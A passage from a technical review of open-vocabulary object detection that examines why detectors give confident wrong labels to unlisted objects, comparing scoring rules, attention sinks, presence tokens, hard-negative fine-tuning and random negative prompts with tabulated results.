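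Other detectors represent background with the embedding of the word "background" or a learned vector. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Open-Vocabulary Object Detection by Handling Background Samples*, observe that CLIP handles background images badly because it learned by matching images with descriptions. They replace the single fixed vector with one that depends on the scene, which mainly helps the detector recognise oversized regions as background. *Learning to Prompt for Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision-Language Model* (2022) conjectures that background varies too much for one learned vector to lie close to all of it. Unknown objects vary at least as much, so there is little reason to expect one vector to lie close to both a dog and a fallen branch.

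### Sigmoid scores

Sigmoid scores don't have to sum to one. *Discriminative Learning of Open-Vocabulary Object Retrieval and Localization by Negative Phrase Augmentation* (2017) uses the sigmoid partly because nobody can define a background class when the vocabulary is open.

Suppose a detector multiplies each cosine by 100, subtracts 26 and applies the sigmoid, so that a cosine of 0.26 gives 50%. The dog then scores 1.8% for "car" and less than 0.1% for each of the other names. The "car" score now reflects the weak match, and almost any threshold would remove it.

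A strong match with the wrong name still produces a confident wrong label. If "wolf" were on the list, the dog might have a cosine of 0.30 with it, and the sigmoid would turn that into a score of 98%. The detector has no entry that could compete with "wolf", because no part of it has learned to recognise objects that are not on the list.

When every score is low, the detector returns nothing, just as it does for an empty stretch of road, and the dog goes unreported.

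Miller and colleagues point out that a sigmoid score gives the same results as cosine similarity in their tests, because the sigmoid always rises with its input and so doesn't change the order of the detections. The detectors with the highest and lowest precision at 95% recall in those tests both use a sigmoid. The detectors differ in many other ways, but this result doesn't suggest that the choice of function determines how well a detector rejects unknown objects.

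### Prompts for absent classes

Early-fusion detectors have a similar problem inside their fusion layers, where the attention weights over the words in the prompt must sum to one. Ruis and colleagues traced the false tractor detection in the golden retriever photograph to this step.

They suggest that ordinary training never corrects the fault. Training images contain at least one of the prompted classes, so the model only has to weaken the influence of the irrelevant words until they score below the right one. When an image contains none of the prompted classes, the weak influence that remains is the strongest class signal in the image.

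To measure the effect, Ruis and colleagues used LVIS, whose annotators recorded some classes that are definitely absent from each image. They prompted each detector with one class at a time. They calculated the usual AP from prompts for classes in the image, and counted every box above the score threshold as a false positive when the class was absent. They then raised the threshold until false positives per absent prompt fell to a set limit, and recalculated AP from the remaining detections.

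At a threshold of 0.25, LLMDet with the Swin-B image encoder produced 2.4 false positives per absent prompt. Its AP was 0.466 with no limit on false positives, but 0.047 when they were limited to 0.01 per absent prompt. The table compares it with three other detectors and includes attention sinks, the remedy described below.

| Detector | Type | AP, no limit | AP, limit 0.05 | AP, limit 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
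| YOLO-World L | Late interaction | 0.245 | 0.238 | 0.189 |
| OV-DINO | Late interaction | 0.349 | 0.316 | 0.274 |
| Grounding DINO | Early fusion | 0.396 | 0.098 | 0.037 |
| Grounding DINO with sinks | Early fusion | 0.359 | 0.152 | 0.073 |
| LLMDet Swin-B | Early fusion | 0.466 | 0.125 | 0.047 |
| LLMDet Swin-B with sinks | Early fusion | 0.499 | 0.349 | 0.222 |

At the strictest limit, OV-DINO keeps 79% of its AP and LLMDet Swin-B keeps 10%, so LLMDet is far worse for a user who often asks about objects that aren't in the image, despite its better benchmark score. The comparison between the two families is less clear-cut than it looks, because Ruis and colleagues class OV-DINO as late interaction even though its paper's title includes "selective fusion".

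The choice of absent word made almost no difference to the number of false positives. The 57 LVIS classes that overlap with COCO, which represent common objects, averaged 2.3 false positives per image, and so did the other 1,146. The number of medium-sized and large objects in the image mattered more, and correlated moderately (0.34) with the number of false positives. Ruis and colleagues infer that the detector puts boxes around objects whatever the prompt, then attaches the prompted word to them.

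Adding more names of absent objects to the prompt doesn't help, because the detector picks one of them as the label. Training with many negative examples hasn't removed the problem either. Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro and DINO-X, two later closed models, still make confident errors of this kind, such as labelling a red panda as Jenga blocks.

### Attention sinks

Ruis and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. They add a few meaningless tokens, called attention sinks, to the end of the prompt and treat them as ordinary classes. Image features that match none of the real words can attend to the sinks instead. If the detector labels a box as a sink, the user discards the box.

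A good sink must attract more attention than an irrelevant word but less than a correct one, like the negative entry in the softmax example. No single type of sink worked for every model. Random vectors were best for Grounding DINO, the average of all word vectors for GLIP and MM-Grounding DINO, and a short string of brackets for LLMDet. Sixty-four images were enough to choose among them. The smallest LLMDet did best with 24 sinks, though the first eight gave most of the gain.

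With a limit of 0.01, sinks raised the AP of LLMDet Swin-B from 0.047 to 0.222. Grounding DINO also improved, but only from 0.037 to 0.073. Most of the remaining errors were confusions between similar things, such as a Labrador labelled as a cocker spaniel. Late-interaction models make these errors too.

Sinks sometimes remove correct detections. With no limit on false positives, they lowered AP on LVIS for three of the six models and raised it for the other three. In a second test, on COCO images, the AP of the smallest LLMDet fell from 0.590 to 0.519. Some correct detections with low scores, such as a bicycle in one example, dropped below the threshold. A user who only prompts for objects that are in the picture may therefore be better off without sinks.

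Ruis and colleagues also tried training the sinks, which brought no improvement, and switching off the attention heads that responded most to absent words, which helped less and harmed correct detections more. Another method was to paste a picture of a tractor into the margin when prompting for tractors, so that the prompt always had something to match. This worked for prominent objects but not for small ones, and it requires an example picture of every object the user might ask for.

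### Absent prompts and unlisted objects

With an absent prompt, no listed class is in the image, so the detector should return no detections. An OOV object, however, usually appears alongside objects that are on the list. In the street image, "car" is on the list and "dog" is not, so the detector has to label the cars and reject the dog.

In a mixed scene, attention has at least one suitable word to go to, as it did when Ruis and colleagues added "grass" to the tractor prompt, so the fault in the fusion layers may do less harm. Their measurements don't show how much less, because they prompted with one class at a time. If the dog is alone on an empty road, none of the three named objects is present and both problems occur together. The second run in Miller and colleagues' protocol tests this case.

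Sinks, as Ruis and colleagues use them, do not improve OOV recall, because the user discards every box with a sink label. A user could keep those boxes and mark them as unknown, but Ruis and colleagues did not test how many contain real objects.

### Scores that depend on size and wording

Even when a detector finds the right object under the right name, its score depends on things that have little to do with whether the label is correct. In *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, Soon and Hsieh (2026) prompted three detectors with the correct category for 640 image-category pairs from COCO. Small objects cover less than 32 × 32 pixels, and large ones cover at least 96 × 96.

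| Detector | Average score, small objects | Average score, large objects |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.180 | 0.520 |
| OWL-ViT | 0.085 | 0.279 |
| YOLO-World | 0.145 | 0.615 |

Soon and Hsieh explain the pattern as an effect of averaging. A region's feature vector is an average over its pixels, and with fewer pixels the average is noisier, so the vector points further away from the direction of the correct name. They derive the expected score as

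$$\mathbb{E}[s\mid a]\approx\cos\theta\left(1-\frac{\kappa}{2a}\right)$$

where $a$ is the area in pixels, $\theta$ the angle between the noise-free vector and the name, and $\kappa$ a constant for the amount of noise.

The measurements are more convincing than the explanation. OWL-ViT predicts each box from a single token, so it doesn't average over a region. By the formula, the score should also rise fastest among small objects and then level off, but Grounding DINO's average rose by 0.14 from small to medium objects and by 0.20 from medium to large. Soon and Hsieh use a rough measure of occlusion to rule it out as the cause, but acknowledge that resolution, clutter and candidate box quality may contribute.

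The wording of the prompt affects the score about as much as object size does. In a second experiment, Soon and Hsieh kept the image and the box fixed and made the prompt gradually more general, for example from "a dog" to "a pet", "an animal" and "an object". Across eight categories of large objects, Grounding DINO's average score fell from 0.403 for the specific name to 0.194 for "an object". In a related comparison, small objects averaged 0.171 with the specific name and 0.071 with "an object".

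This is a problem for anyone who adds "object" to the list as a reject word. It does no harm when "dog" is also on the list, because "dog" should score highest. But if "dog" is missing and "horse" is on the list, "object" has to outscore "horse". Soon and Hsieh didn't measure how high wrong but specific names score. If "horse" scores more than about 0.19 on a large dog, it will outscore "object" at its typical score. For a small dog, "object" may score highest and still be useless, because a score of 0.07 falls below most thresholds.

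Results from another detector suggest that detectors often draw boxes around unknown objects but score them poorly. In *YOLO-UniOW*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested the word "object" as a label for unknowns on a benchmark where 20 of 80 classes were known. With this label, the detector found 48.8% of the labelled unknown objects. They then tuned the embedding of "object", used it to train a separate "unknown" embedding, and froze the parts of the detector that draw boxes. Recall rose to 80.6%, and the number of unknown objects given known labels fell from 2,827 to 1,609. Because the box-drawing parts did not change, the extra objects must have come mostly from better scores for boxes the detector could already draw.

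This is a good result, but recall doesn't measure how many of the "unknown" boxes were wrong. The tuning data also contained boxes for a wide range of everyday objects, very probably including many of the benchmark's unknowns.

### One threshold for every object

Size bias makes it hard to set a single threshold. In Soon and Hsieh's test, the threshold must drop to 0.129 to find half of the small objects, but only to 0.476 to find half of the large ones. Raising the threshold to filter out errors on large objects also discards many correct detections of distant pedestrians.

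Open-set errors may also score higher on large objects. Soon and Hsieh did not show this, because they prompted only for categories that were in the image, but Ruis and colleagues found a correlation between false positives and the number of larger objects, which makes it plausible. If so, a large unlisted object could score higher under a wrong name than a small listed object does under the right one.

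Setting a separate threshold for each object size solves only part of the problem. Even when Soon and Hsieh used the correct labels to choose the best threshold for each size, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by 0.102 for large objects and by only 0.001 for small ones. Correct and incorrect detections of small objects have such similar scores that no threshold separates them well.

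Soon and Hsieh also tried rescaling the scores by raising each one to the power $1/T$, with $T$ = 1.28 for small objects and 1 for large ones, so a small object's score of 0.10 becomes 0.17. They tested this correction on 79 image-category pairs with both small and large objects. The ten highest-scoring detections correctly found 41.5% of all small objects, up from 34.7% without the correction. AP over all objects fell from 0.500 to 0.476, because the correction also raises the scores of false detections of small objects.

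### Checking whether the named object is there

A detector can also estimate separately whether an object is present. SAM 3 does this with a token that uses the whole image to estimate the probability that the prompted object appears in it. Carion and colleagues describe each candidate box's match score as the probability that the box matches the prompt, given that the object is present. The final score is the product of the two probabilities. If the presence probability for "tractor" is 0.05 and a dog's box has a match score of 0.90, the final score is 0.045.

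In a comparison of shorter training runs, this token raised the score for presence decisions from 0.77 to 0.82, but accuracy in outlining objects that were present fell from 65.4 to 63.4. The token helps more when the prompted object is absent than when it appears alongside an OOV object. If the street contains a real car, the presence probability for "car" is correctly high, and only the match score can keep the dog from being labeled "car".

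A second model can do the checking instead. Carion and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model that can also process images, to check whether SAM 3 had found every instance of a phrase. Replacing SAM 3's own presence score with this model's output raised the score for presence decisions from 0.82 to 0.86.

*Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory* (Paul, Butani and Martinson, 2026) tested verification for a robot that answers "where is X?" from stored pictures of an apartment. The system retrieves five candidate pictures, either by comparing CLIP embeddings or by searching captions. Another model then picks one or answers that the object isn't there. About 30% of the queries named absent objects. In the table, specificity is the share of those queries that the system correctly rejected, and recall is the share of present objects for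 which it returned a correct picture.

| How the system searches and checks | Specificity | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Caption search, language model reads the captions | 8.5% | 76.8% |
| Caption search, SAM 3 checks the pictures | 92.5% | 63.8% |
| Caption search, language model sees captions and SAM 3's scores | 77.5% | 78.3% |
| CLIP search, SAM 3 checks the pictures | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| SAM 3 checks every stored picture | 67.6% | 72.5% |

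Without access to the pictures, the language model accepted more than 90% of absent objects, often because the object was plausible in the room. Using SAM 3 as the checker raised specificity to as much as 92.5%, but recall fell by 13 points compared with the language model alone. When the language model was also given SAM 3's scores, the system recovered the recall but lost some specificity. SAM 3 was worse at rejecting absent objects when it checked every picture, since each extra picture is another chance for a false positive. It also found fewer objects from descriptions, such as "backpack by the couch", than from short names.

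Users can apply the same idea to single boxes, and Ruis and colleagues report that practitioners already use CLIP to check what a detector has found. If CLIP compares the dog's box only with the word "car", the user still has to decide whether a cosine of 0.22 is high enough. A model trained to accept or reject a label, such as Carion and colleagues' verifier, has been trained on examples of both answers.

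## Does training on the known classes make rejection worse?

If overfitting causes the confident wrong labels, as Su and colleagues claim, a detector should be worse at rejecting unlisted objects after training on the listed classes than before. A few studies allow this comparison, and their results depend on what the training data contain.

### The argument and its assumptions

The argument starts from the training loss, which rewards a high similarity between a labelled region and its name. For a softmax detector, the loss for a region whose correct entry is $y$ is $L=-\log p_y$. Its slope with respect to the similarity $s_j$ is

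$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=\frac{p_j-\mathbb{1}[j=y]}{\tau}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[j=y]$ is 1 for the correct entry and 0 for all others. Training moves each similarity in the direction that lowers the loss, so the similarity with the correct name rises and the others fall. This much follows from the formula and needs no experiment.

The next step in the argument is that rejection is never the correct answer in training. This is only partly true for ordinary detectors. Their training includes many background regions, for which every class name is wrong, but few of these regions show a clear object that isn't on the list. For a detector that takes one phrase at a time, the claim holds if the training prompts name only things that are in the picture.

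A related problem is that training usually treats unlabelled objects in the images as background. *Learning Background Prompts to Discover Implicit Knowledge for Open Vocabulary Object Detection* argues that using a single background vector loses the information that tells these objects apart, and that the large number of labelled examples biases the detector towards the labelled classes. Some detectors also learn to copy CLIP's features, so one loss pulls the region of an unlabelled dog towards CLIP's vector for it while another pulls it towards the background vector.

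Li and colleagues' remedy sorts the background regions into clusters by their CLIP features and learns a separate prompt for each. The loss rewards the total probability of all these clusters plus a leftover background entry, so a region doesn't have to fit any one of them. They designed this to improve detection of new classes whose names the user supplies, not to reject classes missing from the list.

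The last step in the overfitting argument, that the features of unlisted objects drift towards the nearest known class, is an assumption, and it conflicts with the point about background. Suppose a training image contains an unlabelled dog, and the detector currently gives it a 97.6% probability of being a car. If training treats the dog as background, the slope of the loss with respect to the dog's similarity with "car" is 0.976 divided by the temperature. For a real car with the same probability, the slope's size is only 0.024 divided by the temperature. Training therefore pushes the dog's similarity with "car" down about 40 times as strongly as it pushes the real car's similarity up.

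Training that treats unlabelled objects as background lowers their similarity to the known class names, so the detector should give them fewer false labels and ignore more of them. Nothing lowers the similarity for objects that never appear in the training images, so it is more plausible that these become more similar to the known classes. The changes that make cars match "car" better might also make these objects match it better, but this would need to be measured.

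### What OOVDet shows

Su and colleagues support the overfitting claim with example images. Their baseline often labels unknown objects as known classes with high confidence, which they say indicates "severe overfitting to the predefined vocabulary". The images don't establish that training on the known classes caused these errors, because the detector might have made the same ones before it.

They also plot the detector's features with and without their density constraint. Without the constraint, the OOV objects lie close to the known clusters. With it, the objects lie in the gaps between those clusters. Both plots come from trained detectors, so they show the effect of the constraint, not the effect of training on the known classes.

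The baseline also differs from the situation in the argument, because its training included examples where the correct answer was a refusal. Su and colleagues explain in an appendix that they gave RegionCLIP an extra entry for the OOV class and trained it on uncertain regions that stood in for unknown objects. It still gave listed names to thousands of unknown objects. Either the uncertain regions were poor substitutes for unknown objects, or a lack of refusal examples in training is not the main cause of these errors.

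The results for listed classes show a clearer sign of overfitting. On the smaller benchmark, the baseline's mAP is 76.2% for seen classes and 8.7% for unseen ones. The loss that Su and colleagues print may explain this gap. It compares each region with the names of both seen and unseen classes, but only seen classes have labelled regions. The unseen names are therefore always wrong answers, and training pushes every region away from them. Some of the gap may also come from differences in difficulty between the classes.

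But a detector that is biased towards its seen classes and detects unseen ones poorly can still mark more unknown objects than a less biased one. In the same table, one rival method has an unseen mAP of 3.6% and an OOV recall of 47.4%, while another has 15.5% and 40.8%.

### Fine-tuning without refusals

The most striking example of damage from training is SAM 3, whose presence token estimates whether the prompted object is anywhere in the image. Carion and colleagues compute the classification loss for individual boxes only when the object is present, so only the presence token learns to reject prompts for absent objects.

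The token outputs a probability $\pi$ that the named object is in the image. The standard loss for such a yes-or-no decision is $-\log \pi$ when the object is present and $-\log(1-\pi)$ when it is absent. If every training prompt names something in the image, only the first term occurs, and the model can minimise it by setting $\pi$ to 1 regardless of the image or prompt. SAM 3's original training avoided this because in 88.5% of the image-phrase pairs in its main human-checked dataset, the phrase names something absent from the image.

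Most specialised datasets have no such pairs. *SAM3-LoRA* (Malaisree, Youwai and colleagues, 2026) adapted SAM 3 to find cracks, concrete spalling and water ingress in tunnel linings. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here with 0.12% or 1.34% as many parameters as the full model. The prompts for each image were the names of the kinds of damage labelled in it, so every prompt had at least one match.

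They report that fine-tuning on such prompts alone makes the presence token fire for any prompt. Given the prompt "car", the model returned the crack, an open-set error.

None of their ten metrics could reveal the problem, because they computed all ten on prompts that had a match in the image. One of them, a recall score, rose from 0.574 to 1.000 on a second dataset of concrete surfaces. It appears to be the share of image-prompt pairs for which the model returned something, since 0.574 is 27 of the 47 test pairs. A model that returned something for every prompt, including "car", would also score 1.000.

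Malaisree and colleagues observed the collapse but did not measure how often it happens. They acknowledge that they have no benchmark of absent prompts, so we don't know how large the effect is or how much of it their remedy removes.

### Teaching the model to refuse

The remedy is to add hard-negative prompts, for which the correct answer is an empty set of boxes. Malaisree and colleagues use two kinds:

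- **Absent damage types.** For every image, they prompt for each damage type that has no label there. An image of water ingress comes with the prompts "crack" and "concrete spalling", and the correct answer to both is nothing.
- **Everyday objects.** They add up to three names per image from a pool of twenty, such as "car", "person" and "bicycle". They remove any name that shares a word with a damage type, so "water" can't contradict "water ingress".

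When Malaisree and colleagues chose the negatives at random, the prompts for all three damage types marked the same region. A model can learn that a crack is not a car without learning to tell it from spalling, so the damage types had to appear as negatives every time.

They also kept the text encoder frozen, because training it on so few names made the model worse at returning nothing for an absent concept. They expect the frozen encoder to help the model reject names not used in training. The text vector for "plane" is close to the one for "car" and far from the one for "crack", so training the model to reject "car" should also help it reject "plane". They did not measure this, and they warn that the model may still return a crack when given a near-synonym such as "fracture".

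Hard negatives also depend on complete labels. *Hi-OPD* (2026), which trains a detector for aerial and satellite images, points out that a dataset may contain unlabelled objects of a category. If annotators marked the planes at an airport but not the cars, using "car" as a negative prompt teaches the detector to reject real cars. *Hi-OPD* therefore leaves such categories out of its negatives.

*ExpAlign* (2026) found that the choice of negative names also noticeably affected the detection of rare classes. It suggests that good negatives are far enough from the real class names not to interfere with them, but close enough for the model to learn from. There is no standard measure for judging a set of negatives in advance.

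The best measurement of what refusals contribute is still Carion and colleagues' comparison of training runs with and without hard negatives, although it concerns SAM 3's own training and not later fine-tuning. Their full results show how quickly the gain levels off:

| Hard negatives per image | Score for presence decisions | Accuracy of outlines when the object is present |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 62.4 |
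| 5 | 0.62 | 62.9 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 62.4 |
| 30 | 0.68 | 62.8 |

The first five negatives gave three quarters of the improvement. All four models would have scored about the same on a test that used only objects that were present. These results support the part of the overfitting argument that concerns missing refusals, but they don't show that features drift towards known classes.

### A measured before-and-after comparison

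*SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (Wu, Liu and Zhen, 2026) measures how fine-tuning changes SAM 3's presence decisions. Wu, Liu and Zhen trained the model on seven tasks, such as finding camouflaged objects, shadows, mirrors and edges, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA. They tested it on Carion and colleagues' general benchmark of ordinary noun phrases and on prompts related to the new tasks.

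| Version of SAM 3 | Presence decisions, general benchmark | Returns a result when the concept is present | Returns nothing when it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.815 | 35.9% | 99.6% |
| Original, presence score fixed at 1 | – | 90.5% | 22.4% |
| All weights fine-tuned | 0.740 | 98.2% | 86.7% |
| Fine-tuned with LoRA | 0.707 | 98.2% | 89.2% |

On the general benchmark, decisions about whether an object is present became clearly worse, which accounts for almost all of the drop in the overall score. The overall score is the product of the presence score and a score for accuracy on present objects, so dividing it by the presence score gives a rough estimate of that accuracy. The estimate fell only from about 66 to 65.8 with full fine-tuning and to 64.8 with LoRA.

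This happened even though the fine-tuned models were trained on the same data as Wu and colleagues' method. The data included everyday categories from LVIS and images verified to lack the prompted concept. Training on some negatives is evidently not enough to preserve a skill the original model learned from a much larger and more varied set.

On the new tasks, the original model's 99.6% rejection rate is misleading because the model also returned nothing for most concepts that were present. It accepted the prompt "camouflaged object" for only 2% of the images in a test set where every image shows one. It was also sensitive to wording, accepting "glass" for 93% of images of transparent objects but "see-through object" for only 1%. Fine-tuning made the model respond far more often when the concept was present, but correct refusals fell by 10 to 13 points. Fixing the presence score at 1 gave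 a similar gain but eliminated most refusals, so fine-tuning did more than loosen the threshold.

Wu and colleagues avoid the damage by training copies of some of SAM 3's parts and leaving the original weights alone, so the original's outputs stay exactly the same when the two run side by side. The copies can still lose general skills. Without LVIS categories in the training mix, their outlines of other LVIS categories overlapped less with the correct ones (an IoU of 0.728, compared with 0.839 when the mix included LVIS categories and 0.831 for the original SAM 3). This is good evidence that narrow training weakens a model's broad vocabulary, although it measures how well the model outlines objects that are present, not how well it rejects others.

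### Plain and prompt-tuned YOLO-World

Zhang and colleagues' comparison is closer to the usual OOV setting, because the detector receives a whole list of class names and the test images contain objects from classes not on the list. They tested YOLO-World as released and after prompt tuning with CoOp, which replaces the words around a class name, such as "a photo of", with vectors learned from labelled examples. Here CoOp learned three vectors of 512 numbers each, and the rest of the detector stayed frozen.

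They did this twice, using the 20 everyday classes of PASCAL VOC as the known classes in one case and the 10 classes of BDD100K, a driving dataset, in the other. The unknown objects came from COCO and OpenImages, excluding classes that overlap with the known ones. A lower FPR95 is better.

| Known classes | Measure | Plain YOLO-World | Prompt-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | FPR95, unknowns from COCO | 21.3% | 13.9% |
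| VOC | FPR95, unknowns from OpenImages | 48.8% | 47.0% |
| VOC | mAP on known classes | 69.0% | 72.3% |
| BDD100K | FPR95, unknowns from COCO | 40.4% | 47.0% |
| BDD100K | FPR95, unknowns from OpenImages | 8.2% | 15.1% |
| BDD100K | mAP on known classes | 22.5% | 26.1% |

Tuning on the known classes improved both rejection and AUROC with VOC, and worsened both with BDD100K. Detection of the known classes improved in each case, so better known-class accuracy did not predict whether rejection would improve. The small improvement on OpenImages may be noise, since Zhang and colleagues report no measure of variation for these results.

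The VOC result shows that training on known classes doesn't always harm rejection. A better prompt can raise the scores of real cars and chairs more than those of other objects, which helps with the low-scoring correct detections that Miller and colleagues found.

The BDD100K result fits the overfitting claim better, but feature drift is unlikely to explain it. All the parameters that compute image features were frozen, and the tuned text could affect those features only through the weight YOLO-World gives to each location. The tuning mainly changed the vectors for the class names. These may have moved closer to the features of unknown objects, perhaps because the prompts had adapted to street scenes while the unknown objects came from everyday photographs.

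The metric may also account for some of the change. The tuned detector finds more objects in the driving classes, and many of the additional ones may be small or distant objects with low scores. If so, the threshold has to drop to keep 95% of the correct detections, and more unknown objects pass even if their scores haven't changed. To check this, Zhang and colleagues would have to report the scores of the unknown objects before and after tuning.

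The harm can be avoided. Adding a training loss on background regions, guided by the names of likely unknown objects, lowered FPR95 with BDD100K to 25.3% on COCO and 7.2% on OpenImages under the same scoring rule. Both are lower than for the plain detector. The detector was still trained on the known classes, so the outcome depends heavily on what else the training includes.

### How much of the failure is overfitting?

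Overfitting can make rejection much worse, but it doesn't explain most of the failure in the direct comparisons available. With BDD100K and unknowns from COCO, plain YOLO-World had an FPR95 of 40.4%, and prompt tuning added 6.6 points. With OpenImages, tuning added 6.9 points to a baseline of 8.2%, so tuning accounts for nearly half of the final figure. With VOC, tuning added nothing.

Models that were not fine-tuned on the listed classes also fail in other tests, as CLIP did in Ming and colleagues' ImageNet test. A remedy that only prevents overfitting would not fix these errors.

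Even without fine-tuning, YOLO-World had already learned from labelled boxes, very probably including cars and people. The comparison therefore isolates only the effect of the final round of training, and earlier rounds may have caused some of the errors the model made before fine-tuning.

The case for overfitting is strongest when a model has learned to refuse and then trains on data with few or no refusals, as in the SAM 3 results. Overfitting is less convincing as a general explanation for why a dog gets the label "car", because the scoring rule can produce that label from a weak match without any fine-tuning.

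### An experiment that would separate the causes

A controlled experiment would take several copies of one detector and train each further in a different way, using the same number of images and steps for each.

| Further training | What the copy shows |
|---|---|
| None | How often the detector fails before fine-tuning |
| Boxes of classes that are not on the test list | Whether fine-tuning on any classes does harm |
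| Boxes of the listed classes, with unlabelled regions left out of the loss | The effect of training on the listed classes |
| The same boxes, with unlabelled regions treated as background | The effect of the background label |
| The same boxes, with verified absent prompts added | The effect of teaching refusals |

The copy trained on other classes is the most important control. If it rejects unknown objects as badly as the copies trained on the listed classes, the cause is a general loss of skill rather than a bias towards the listed names. The researchers could swap the two sets of classes and repeat the test to check that the result doesn't depend on which classes are easier.

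The unknown test objects must come from outside the training classes and include one group that appears unlabelled in the training images and another that doesn't appear there. Training treats unlabelled objects as background, so the detector should mostly ignore the first group. If training also makes the detector more likely to give unknown objects known names, that should be easier to see in the second group.

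Every copy should score the same fixed set of boxes, to separate changes in how the detector labels objects from changes in where it draws boxes. A second run with each copy's own boxes would show how many objects it ignores. The threshold should let each copy find the same share of all annotated known objects. FPR95 instead sets the threshold to keep 95% of the detector's own correct detections, a set that changes as the detector improves.

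For each unknown object, they should also record the cosine similarity with the best-matching listed name before and after training. If these similarities rise only in the copies that train on the listed classes, features or name vectors are moving closer together. If the similarities stay the same but more errors pass, the threshold or the scoring rule is responsible. Su and colleagues could run a first version of this comparison with little extra work by testing their RegionCLIP baseline before and after its 120,000 training steps.

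## Can extra negative prompts absorb unknown objects?

In the street scene, a fourth entry on the list can stop the detector from labeling the dog "car" if it matches the dog better than "car" does. "Dog" would work, but the user doesn't know that a dog will appear, so researchers have tried other entries, from random vectors to lists of thousands of nouns.

Miller and colleagues tried the most direct approach, naming so many classes that few objects fall outside the list, and it made image classifiers worse. The nouns they added were moderately close to the ImageNet classes, since each shared a grandparent but not a parent with one of them in WordNet's hierarchy. The researchers seem to have treated these nouns as ordinary classes, so an unknown picture labelled with one of them would still count as an open-set error. The test therefore shows the harm from a longer list, but not how well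 the same nouns would work as reject labels.

### Random words and vectors

Miller and colleagues also tried meaningless reject labels. Some were random words of two to eight characters, such as "braxl", which they passed through the text encoder. Others were random vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and spread as the class-name embeddings. The detector rejected any region whose best match was one of these negatives.

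The table shows COCO results for three of the seven detectors. The last column, derived from the published percentages, gives the number of correct detections that remain at a threshold strict enough to make 95% of the accepted detections correct.

| Detector | Added negatives | Open-set errors | Correct detections | mAP | Correct detections at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegionCLIP | None | 493,949 | 15,752 | 44.6% | 6,190 |
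| RegionCLIP | 100 words | 154,262 | 15,178 | 44.0% | 6,540 |
| RegionCLIP | 5 vectors | 5,062 | 8,828 | 27.0% | 3,940 |
| Detic | None | 495,200 | 14,670 | 39.1% | 6,190 |
| Detic | 5 vectors | 6,346 | 10,070 | 30.6% | 6,220 |
| Detic | 100 vectors | 0 | 371 | 0.7% | 371 |
| OV-DETR | None | 1,485,600 | 15,818 | 43.0% | 7,480 |
| OV-DETR | 100 words | 239,118 | 13,433 | 40.1% | 7,480 |

Five random vectors removed 99% of RegionCLIP's open-set errors, but also 44% of its correct detections. With 100 vectors, Detic made no open-set errors and scored 100% on AuPR, precision at 95% recall and recall at 95% precision. These measures cover only the correct detections that remain, and Detic had 371 left.

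Miller and colleagues found that only OV-DETR gained a clear benefit with little downside. Adding a hundred random words as negative prompts removed 84% of its errors and raised its AuPR from 75.8% to 84.7%. But AuPR, too, is relative only to the correct detections that remain, and the gain disappears in absolute numbers. At 95% precision, OV-DETR keeps about 7,480 correct detections with or without the words. At low precision, an ordinary score threshold does better than the words. It can cut the errors to about 240,000 while keeping about 15,000 correct detections, whereas the words leave 13,433.

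OV-DETR scores names with a sigmoid, so an added word can remove a detection but can't change the scores of the detections that remain. The added words mostly removed errors that a score threshold would have caught anyway. RegionCLIP uses a softmax, and adding 100 random words produced a small but real gain of about 6% more correct detections at 95% precision.

Results were just as uneven for the image classifiers. In CLIP and ALIGN, random words mostly removed errors that already had low scores. In ImageBind, 2,500 random words removed more than half of the errors, including some confident ones, but lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 68.4%. In CoCa, 2,500 random vectors removed only 134 of 50,000 errors. Miller and colleagues found that some negatives, such as the string "awy" in ImageBind, worked much better than others, which is a reason to choose negatives deliberately. For the detectors,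 they could not trace the uneven results to architecture or training.

### How OOVDet makes its OOV prompt

OOVDet's negative prompt is a vector with no words behind it. Su and colleagues assume that unknown meanings are more likely to lie in the sparse parts of the embedding space, so they look for a point that is unlikely to belong to any known class. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Write many prompts for each listed class.** ChatGPT rewrites question-and-answer templates, in which the question asks what object is in the region and the answer names the class. The text encoder turns each variant into a vector $T_{ij}$, the $j$-th prompt of class $i$.
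2. **Find the centre of each class.** The average of its vectors, $\mu_i$, also serves as the ordinary prompt embedding of that class.
3. **Estimate the spread.** All classes share one covariance matrix, which describes how far the prompts scatter around their centres in each direction:

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac{1}{K|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{|Q|}\left(T_{ij}+\alpha\, m\odot\varepsilon-\mu_i\right)\left(T_{ij}+\alpha\, m\odot\varepsilon-\mu_i\right)^{\top}+\beta I$$

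   Here $|Q|$ is the number of prompts per class, $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $m$ is a random mask of zeros and ones that switches the noise off in some coordinates. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the amount of noise and of a fixed extra spread in every direction.
4. **Draw candidates and rank them.** Each candidate $v$ comes from the Gaussian distribution around one class centre. Its Mahalanobis distance is its distance from that centre, measured in units of the spread in each direction:

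$$D_i(v)=\sqrt{(v-\mu_i)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}(v-\mu_i)}$$

5. **Keep the least likely candidate.** The candidate with the largest distance becomes the embedding of the OOV class.

The idea comes from *VOS* (2022), which fits Gaussians with a shared covariance to the visual features of known objects and samples from their low-likelihood regions. Su and colleagues apply the same idea to text.

### How unusual is the least likely candidate?

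The ranking step has little effect, because the vector it selects is close to an ordinary random draw. Text vectors in the standard version of OOVDet have 1,024 dimensions, and in that many dimensions almost all draws from a Gaussian lie at nearly the same distance from the centre. The typical Mahalanobis distance is $\sqrt{1024}=32$, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. The most extreme of 1,000 draws lies at about 34.3, or 7% farther out than a typical one. Su and colleagues don't state how many candidates they draw, but even a million draws would raise that figure only to about 11%. The direction of the selected vector therefore depends mostly on chance.

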